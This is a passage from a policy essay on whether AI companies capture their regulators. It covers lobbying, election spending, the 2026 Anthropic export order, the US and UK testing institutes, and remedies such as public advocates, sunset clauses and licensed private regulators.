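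Counting lobbying and failed bills can also understate industry influence. A legislator who expects a fierce campaign against a bill may never write it, so there will be no lobbying or failed bill to count.

### Spending on lobbyists and elections

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates from official disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). By comparison, the US government's testing centre for AI models gets $2.5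 million a quarter.

Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

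The AI companies were divided. One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First both lost important races. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

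White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI groups together with cryptocurrency groups, which spent considerably more. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats are hard to reconcile with Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but they don't show that the money had no effect. Republicans did badly overall, and Democrats won control of Congress, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. A donor can also gain influence without changing who wins. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency groups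 get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, and that they spend on safe seats partly to reward loyalty. We will know more about the AI groups' influence when the new Congress votes on AI bills.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied and withdrew both models (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on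 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

A regulator ordered a company to shut down its newest products three days after their release, which would be unlikely if the company had captured the regulator. A rival could have asked for the order, but there is no public evidence that one did, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its own next release.

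Political control is a better explanation. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, and it used an export law because no law gave it power over releases. But officials who disliked the company could still have found a real flaw, in which case the order was a clumsy kind of safety regulation.

Why the order ended is less clear. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying between April and June, according to the campaign-finance group Issue One. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among the subjects, and the White House and Commerce Department among the offices its lobbyists met. But any company in that position would lobby, whether or not lobbying worked, and ten weeks of the quarter had passed before the order arrived. Officials may have relented because Anthropic persuaded them or because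 it fixed the safeguards. Test results from before and after the review would help show which.

### A testing centre that stopped publishing

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISSI, the government's testing centre, to report informally to one of its own offices. The story, which ABC News carried, relies on two anonymous former officials. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

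If "recently" means the autumn, the new arrangement cannot have caused the centre's silence, which began well before it. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had gone quiet. Earlier political pressure could still explain the silence.

Capture by industry is possible because a developer benefits when a bad result stays private. But nobody has produced evidence that a company asked the centre to keep results private, and OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more support. The case for political control is stronger. The White House forced out Collin Burns after four days as director, apparently because he had worked for Anthropic, and it later planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff. Alternatively, the centre may simply not be finishing its reports because it is small, has no lasting director and is losing staff.

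The silence doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because it is likely under all three. Suppose we start by thinking them equally likely, and put the probability that the centre would stop publishing at 80 per cent under industry capture, 70 per cent under political control and 60 per cent under weakness. The silence then raises the probability of capture only from 33 to 38 per cent.

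Suppose internal records showed that the centre had held back only unfavourable findings about American companies. If the probability of that were 60 per cent under capture, 5 per cent under weakness and 30 per cent under the remaining explanation, the probability of capture would rise to 63 per cent and that of weakness would fall to 5. All these figures are invented, but they show why knowing what the centre withheld would be far more useful than knowing only that it withheld something.

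The explanations can also be true together. Politicians can control a weak agency more easily and can then use it to do favours for companies they like.

### Britain and the European Union

In 2024 the British government promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it has delayed the bill. In a survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of British respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The delay suits most developers, as well as ministers who want to avoid a quarrel with Washington, which objects to foreign rules on American technology companies. UK AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart but still can't compel a developer to do anything, so a lack of money isn't the only reason such institutes are weak.

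The EU's experience suggests that industry does not always win. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to a figure that Wei and colleagues quote. Companies tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which its strictest duties begin. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the AI developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The final Act still regulated general-purpose models, and the Commission can now fine their developers.

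But companies that lose a vote can keep trying to influence the details, when fewer people are watching. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that drafters weakened the EU's Code of Practice at each stage, until its protections for human rights became optional. They also criticise the Commission for taking up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. Both changes favour developers, but they could also have resulted from European governments' own fear of falling behind economically, which companies have worked hard to encourage.

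### How the record does against the test

The table also includes the federal regulator that the Trump administration was planning in the summer of 2026. The plan stalled after several executives called the White House.

| Episode | Did policy move towards industry? | Sign that companies caused it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | No, until the government lifted it | Anthropic's lobbying | The security review |
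| CAISSI's silence | Yes, if it hid bad results | None public | White House control, lack of staff and money |
| Stalled US regulator | Towards some companies and away from others | Calls from three executives | Opposition from David Sacks, the approaching election |
| Delayed British bill | Yes | Lobbying | Relations with the United States |
| Changes to EU rules | Yes, in part | Lobbying and private workshops | Economic worries |

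None of these cases clearly passes. The stalled regulator comes closest, because named executives contacted the White House shortly before a specific plan disappeared. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted such a regulator, so the result was at most a victory for one part of the industry. The draft order was also never published, so it is hard to argue that the public lost a good rule.

Most accusations of capture in AI don't include a definite public-interest benchmark. A simple one would be enough. A critic could propose, for example, that when a government finds a serious flaw in a released model, the public should learn of it within 90 days, unless disclosure would help attackers. Others could then dispute the standard or show that CAISI had met it.

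### Three incompatible accusations

Those who think developers promote regulation to block rivals can draw on the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaign to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profit from the ban. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which implies that the large developers are the bootleggers. On this view, companies can benefit even though the advocates are sincere, by supporting whichever of their proposals would hurt competitors most. Altman told Congress in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and three leading developers now plan to write the industry's standards.

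This accusation fits the proposals better than the laws. The Californian and New York laws exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It warns that other interests might capture an AI regulator, including teachers, doctors and lawyers, whose work AI threatens.

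A second group of critics says that companies have prevented binding rules. Federal law still doesn't require developers to test frontier models before release. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Federal plans for mandatory oversight have since become plans for voluntary oversight, most recently in the accord of September 2026. Companies need little coordination to prevent binding rules, because Congress finds it easier to do nothing than to pass a law.

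Inaction is poor evidence of industry power, because Congress has trouble legislating on most subjects and Trump campaigned against regulation. Industry has also lost some large fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, and several states have passed laws since. But the companies probably still have more influence than their opponents at the federal level, where their defeats have mostly prevented a ban on state rules and have not produced any federal ones.

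The third accusation is that people use the charge of capture to defeat regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of several such accusations from companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later financed Leading the Future. The charge appeals to large investors because it lets them speak as defenders of small start-ups, and almost any safety rule will cost a start-up something.

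A self-interested accuser can still be right, and the worry has serious academic support. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which argues that the industry is especially prone to capture because technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. But the same conditions make it easy for companies to get rules weakened or blocked, so they are reasons to design a regulator carefully and don't by themselves favour having none. For instance, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

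### Evidence that would tell them apart

If developers support a rule mainly to block rivals, they should lose interest in it when legislators exempt small companies or pay those companies' compliance costs. To test this, we would have to look at what developers say in private, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Drafts that lobbyists send to legislators would be especially useful evidence.

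To find out whether companies prevent binding rules, researchers could compare similar bills in states where the industry spent heavily and states where it spent little. They would need to allow for companies spending most where a bill is most likely to pass, which can make lobbying look less effective than it is. Researchers could also compare seats that candidates supported by Leading the Future narrowly won with seats that such candidates narrowly lost. The later votes of the legislators who hold those seats would show how much difference the victories made. There were few close races in 2026, so gathering enough of them may take several elections.

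People who honestly fear capture should be able to name the clause that favours incumbents and accept the rule once legislators remove that clause. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is a partial test. By the time of the primary, the main duties in the amended RAISE Act applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, yet the group still spent $8.1 million against him. The burden on small companies was evidently not its only objection. But the group also opposes separate state laws, so its response to a national law with the same exemption would be a better test.

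The most useful evidence about CAISSI is in its unpublished reports and the messages about them, which the new Congress can demand from January. If the reports are unfinished, weakness is the most likely explanation. If they are complete, the messages may show who decided to hold them back and whether a company asked for this.

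## Ways to reduce dependence, and what they cost

A government doesn't need to prove capture before reducing the dependence that makes it possible. But keeping industry at a distance has drawbacks. Reiss argues that close relations can improve compliance and help officials avoid unintended consequences, and that evidence is needed to tell when these relations serve the public. A good remedy therefore removes harmful influence without cutting off much useful knowledge.

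### A public team that can test models

Britain has gone further than most countries in building its own knowledge of frontier models. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. It can also give more than £15 million to outside researchers, who can build expertise without working for a developer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October. That would raise its yearly budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years.

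According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British government institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one test, its staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days later.

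This is good evidence that a government can hire people who find what developers missed, but weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because it still needs the developers' cooperation. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models, while the institute's website mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if developers choose what to explain. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it softens its findings.

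More money would only partly reduce regulators' dependence on AI companies. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". But a public supercomputer can't run a closed model, because the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For these models, a legal right of access would help more than extra hardware.

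Public investment can also create new dependence. The Treasury's package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is not a regulator, and the credits may help it do valuable work. But its staff will probably build their methods around those two companies' products, and the credits will eventually run out. In the same announcement, Britain's AI minister warned against relying entirely on technology built overseas.

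*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Legal powers would let it demand what it now has to request, but developers might volunteer less if they expected it to use the results against them, as in McCarty's model. Britain could give the powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as that regulator's laboratory, but developers would still know that the regulator would get the results, so this might not reassure them much.

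### Pay, shares and cooling-off periods

Staff at the British institute, apart from its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. Raising the pay of 100 of them by £200,000 each would cost £20 million, or 30 per cent of the institute's current budget, and they would still earn well below what the leading developers pay. Governments can't match that pay, but they may not need to. Many of the institute's staff turned down far more money to work there on what some call a "tour of duty", so a smaller raise might persuade them to stay longer.

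A cooling-off period bars officials from joining the industry for a set time after they leave, which is meant to make them less eager to please a future employer. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office, but he warns that such bans can deter recruits.

The deterrent could be large in AI. Suppose a tester who earns £120,000 in the public sector could move to a developer for £800,000, and the best job outside the industry pays £200,000. A one-year ban would cost the tester £600,000. Spread over three years of public service, that is £200,000 a year, more than the tester's public salary. If the government paid former testers their old salary during the ban, it would cover only a fifth of the loss. Much of the temptation would also remain, since the job at the developer would still be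 available a year later.

Making leniency easier to detect would probably be cheaper. A second tester could repeat a random tenth of all tests without knowing the first result, which would add roughly a tenth to testing costs. This wouldn't discourage anyone from joining, but it would require spare testers.

Making officials sell their shares is easier to justify, because owning shares in a developer gives them no skill the public needs. But selling can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. Someone who sold £10,000 of shares at the earlier price would have given up more than £2 million, ignoring dilution by new shares.

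### Independence from suppliers

An agency that uses AI tools from several companies can switch if one raises its price or withdraws its product. It can also compare their answers, but this removes only some kinds of bias. Suppose, on the scale of leniency used earlier, that every company's model recommends rules that are too lenient by 0.05, and that each also has an independent error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an agency averages the recommendations of n models, its expected loss is

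0.05² + 0.1²/n.

Going from one supplier to four reduces the loss from 0.0125 to 0.005. But even a hundred suppliers couldn't bring it below 0.0025, because averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

Running open-weight models on government machines gives an agency more control, because the vendor can't read the prompts, change the model or take it away. But the agency has to pay for hardware and staff, and the models lag somewhat behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such a lag hardly matters for sorting public comments, but it could matter a great deal for checking a new model's work.

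Both models come from Chinese developers. A Western agency that adopted them would avoid depending on the companies it regulates, but it would need to test for other biases and security flaws. It could also pay a university or a smaller domestic company to adapt an open-weight model for regulatory work, though that would take time and might widen the capability gap.

An agency can keep an AI tool out of work that affects the tool's supplier, much as it keeps officials out of decisions that affect companies they own shares in. The US Transportation Department could write its driverless-car rules without Gemini, because Google's sister company Waymo has an interest in them, and still use Gemini for rules on pipelines. A few rules would take longer to draft. A regulator of frontier AI would find this harder, because it regulates every company that sells a frontier model. It would have to rely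 on open-weight models or work without AI, while the developers' lawyers used the best tools available.

Agencies could also publish the prompts and drafts behind each proposed rule, so outsiders could look for omissions. Storing them costs almost nothing, but companies that wanted to overturn a rule would search them for mistakes, so officials might avoid asking the model useful questions. Publishing only the exchanges that contributed text or analysis to the rule would reduce this problem, though someone would have to decide which ones did.

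### Giving the public a seat

Better staff and tools don't help much if an agency still hears mainly from companies. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, propose adding a public interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group would get all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court.

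A study of 96 Australian regulators found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Cooperation can be efficient, but the same conditions make capture easier. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes capture harder but discourages cooperation.

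*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) illustrates this with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. The figures are the amount of sulphur a company removes each year and the amount it pays.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company follows the spirit of the rules | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades them | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

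In a single encounter, whatever the other does, the company saves money by evading the rules and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict. They end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can give the company a reason to comply by starting out flexible, becoming strict whenever the company evades, and relaxing again once it stops.

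Capture undermines the threat. Suppose 25 tons of sulphur removed are worth $1 million to the public. Once the company evades, a strict response gains the public $1 million and costs the company $2 million. If the agency gives the company's money a weight of α and the public's benefit a weight of 1 − α, it will stay flexible when

2α > 1 − α, or α > 1/3.

An agency can care more about the public than about the company and still be too soft to deter evasion. The company will then evade, which saves it $1 million compared with cooperating but costs the public $2 million.

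Now suppose the company has to spend $300,000 on lobbying to make the agency that soft. Its net gain is $700,000. If three public interest groups can also enforce the rules, the company has to win over all three, because any one of them can take it to court. At $300,000 each, winning over the agency and the three groups would cost $1.2 million, so capture would no longer pay.

Ayres and Braithwaite also think some sympathy for companies is useful. When a company has already cleaned up well, a sympathetic agency won't insist that it clean up another 25 tons at a cost of $2 million. They call this "efficient capture", though under the definitions used so far it isn't capture unless the public interest suffers.

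### When the groups are captured too

A company might capture the groups as well. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to keep the groups' position open to challenge. If a group's leaders sell out, its members can replace them or set up a rival group, so the company can never be sure it has paid off everyone it needs to. They give the example of an Australian consumer federation that had the resources for seats on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked some of the other committees for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it might join later.

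This works only if ordinary members can see what their leaders agreed to. Testing frontier AI makes that difficult, because the most important results may include instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. A government could give a few representatives security clearance, but ordinary members would then have to trust those representatives, as the public now has to trust the testers. The groups may also depend on the same few foundations for money, or on developers for access to models. One funder's decision could then weaken several groups at once, so adding groups would protect the public less than the example suggests.

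A group can also be too aggressive and may prefer a dramatic court case to a workable agreement, because conflict attracts members and donations. In a study of worker safety in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the involvement, and that the study measured complaints, which are a far weaker form of involvement than taking part in negotiations. They expect groups with real power to become more pragmatic.

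Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their reforms are unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection is strongest where a government picks one friendly group for a permanent seat. In their notes, Ayres and Braithwaite mention a possible alternative in which every citizen gets a voucher to give to a group, and the groups with the most vouchers get the seats.

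A business could serve as the third party instead of a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could defend the quality of cars, because they buy so many. Hospitals and insurers might do the same for AI, since they would bear some of the cost of unsafe models and can afford experts. But they would have less reason to defend people who never buy the product.

### Paying for the other side of the argument

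Public interest groups need money to take part effectively in regulation. Von Knebel describes how the Canada Energy Regulator funds non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and participate in hearings. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the AI field and more access to policymaking for civil society. This support might produce useful evidence, since civil society groups already cite more research than businesses do in comments on AI rules. But citing a lot of research doesn't show whether a group is what Tran and colleagues call an "honest broker", which widens the choices before a regulator, or an "issue advocate", which argues for one of them.

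A government could instead employ a public advocate, an official whose job is to argue for the public in front of the regulator. Many American states have such offices for disputes over electricity and gas prices. An office with 20 staff at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year in salaries, equal to 40 per cent of the budget of the US government's testing centre. The office could examine confidential test results that an outside group couldn't see. But the politicians who fund it could shut it down, so it should probably supplement outside groups rather than replace them.

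In formal contrary review, an agency assigns someone on its staff to make the best case against a draft decision before it becomes final. This could help with cognitive capture, because the reviewer has to look for what colleagues take for granted. The New York Fed's experience suggests that the reviewer must not report to the person whose decision is under review, or the objections may be mild. Even with a separate boss, the objections may become a ritual, so the agency should publish its replies. Two Peruvian regulators do something similar with outside comments, explaining alongside each final decision why they accepted or rejected them.

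Reviews delay decisions. If a review takes two weeks and a company wants to release a model in three, the agency will be tempted to skip the review. The agency could save full reviews for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as approving a new kind of test that later rules will depend on.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The supporters of a bad rule must then win a new vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. Companies also have less reason to reorganise around a rule that may soon expire, so they should defend it less strongly, as Coate and Morris's model implies.

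But sunset clauses can remove the wrong rules. Suppose a law that protects the public has a 60 per cent chance of renewal every five years, while a law that favours a well-organised industry has a 90 per cent chance. A law needs three renewals to last 20 years, so the protective law has a 22 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.6³) and the industry's law has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³). If a legislature finds it easier to do nothing, safety rules could expire by default, which would benefit a developer that wants fewer of them.

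Legislatures would do better to put the expiry date on the concession to industry. A law could require government tests of frontier models, for example, but let developers use their own tests for the first two years. If the legislature then did nothing, the government's tests would apply. The expiry date would also make it more credible that the arrangement is temporary, so a government could borrow expertise while it hired testers. But if it hires them too late and the tests aren't ready, officials will probably extend the exemption, as SEC staff indefinitely extended their relief for bond issuers.

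Scheduled reviews are less risky because the rule stays in force during the review, but they are easier to ignore. A review will have more effect if an independent body writes it and the agency must respond publicly by a fixed date.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Another possible remedy is to limit the regulator's discretion. In Laffont and Tirole's model, officials who might hide evidence should have less discretion, because this reduces what companies gain from influencing them. A bright-line rule, such as a duty that applies to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, leaves little to negotiate once it is law.

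Such thresholds go out of date quickly in AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the initial, most expensive stage. He estimates that algorithms become around 400 per cent more efficient each year. Even if the computation needed for a given ability fell by only three quarters each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

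As computing gets cheaper, a computing threshold meant for a few frontier developers may eventually cover smaller ones that can't afford to comply. Ball would therefore regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models, which would also cover models they use only internally. But deciding which companies count and whether their practices are good enough requires expertise that regulators lack.

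A flexible standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable" precautions, can keep up with the technology. But it also gives an agency that relies on developers more chances to accept their view of what is reasonable. Ayres and Braithwaite accept wide discretion but want outside groups to watch how officials use it. They also recommend a ladder of penalties, from persuasion and a warning letter through fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. An agency whose only penalty is drastic can rarely use it, so its threats aren't credible.

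Fixed rules and expert judgement can cover different parts of the same decision. A legislature could set the threshold for who must submit to testing, how soon serious flaws must become public, and the minimum penalty for hiding one. Experts could choose the tests and update them. Like the output floor for banks' risk models, the fixed rules would limit the damage if the experts deferred too much to the companies. The legislature would still have to revise the testing threshold every year or two, and it may fail to do so.

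### A new agency or competing private regulators

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert technology agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They argue that an industry body like FINRA works only alongside public law and a public supervisor. They cite Better Markets, which favours stricter financial regulation and found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even under SEC supervision.

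A broad agency might be harder for AI developers to capture because it would deal with many industries and hear from companies that compete with them. Its staff would also have careers that didn't depend on a handful of employers. But a broad agency could have few people who know frontier models well. Hiring 300 technical staff at $200,000 each would cost $60 million a year in salaries, six times the whole budget of the existing testing centre.

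Ball's main objection is that a central agency would be a chokepoint, where developers and the professions that AI threatens would all press for favourable rules. He also doubts that Congress would pay for it. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties, yet he found it short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems. The funding objection is serious, but it applies to any public remedy that needs money every year. An agency would also need protection from the White House, since Collin Burns lost his job at the testing centre despite his expertise.

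Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators, which would set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition between the regulators would discourage needless paperwork, and a company that influenced one regulator wouldn't control the whole system. To limit conflicts of interest, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, barring recent employees of frontier developers from the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

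The main objection is that developers would choose their own regulator and could look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories seem to have done with their auditors. Random assignment and central payment would weaken that incentive, but they would also remove much of the competition that Ball wants. As a safeguard, he would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence. This would end the legal protection of every developer that regulator had certified, giving careful companies a reason to avoid a lax one.

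That safeguard depends on how likely revocation is. If a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing its protection would cost $400 million, the developer will choose that regulator unless it expects the chance of revocation to be above 5 per cent a year. But revocation would punish several companies, including some that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite found the same weakness in agencies with a single drastic penalty. Smaller penalties, such as fines for inaccurate audits, would be easier to use, but the commission would need its own testers to find the inaccuracies.
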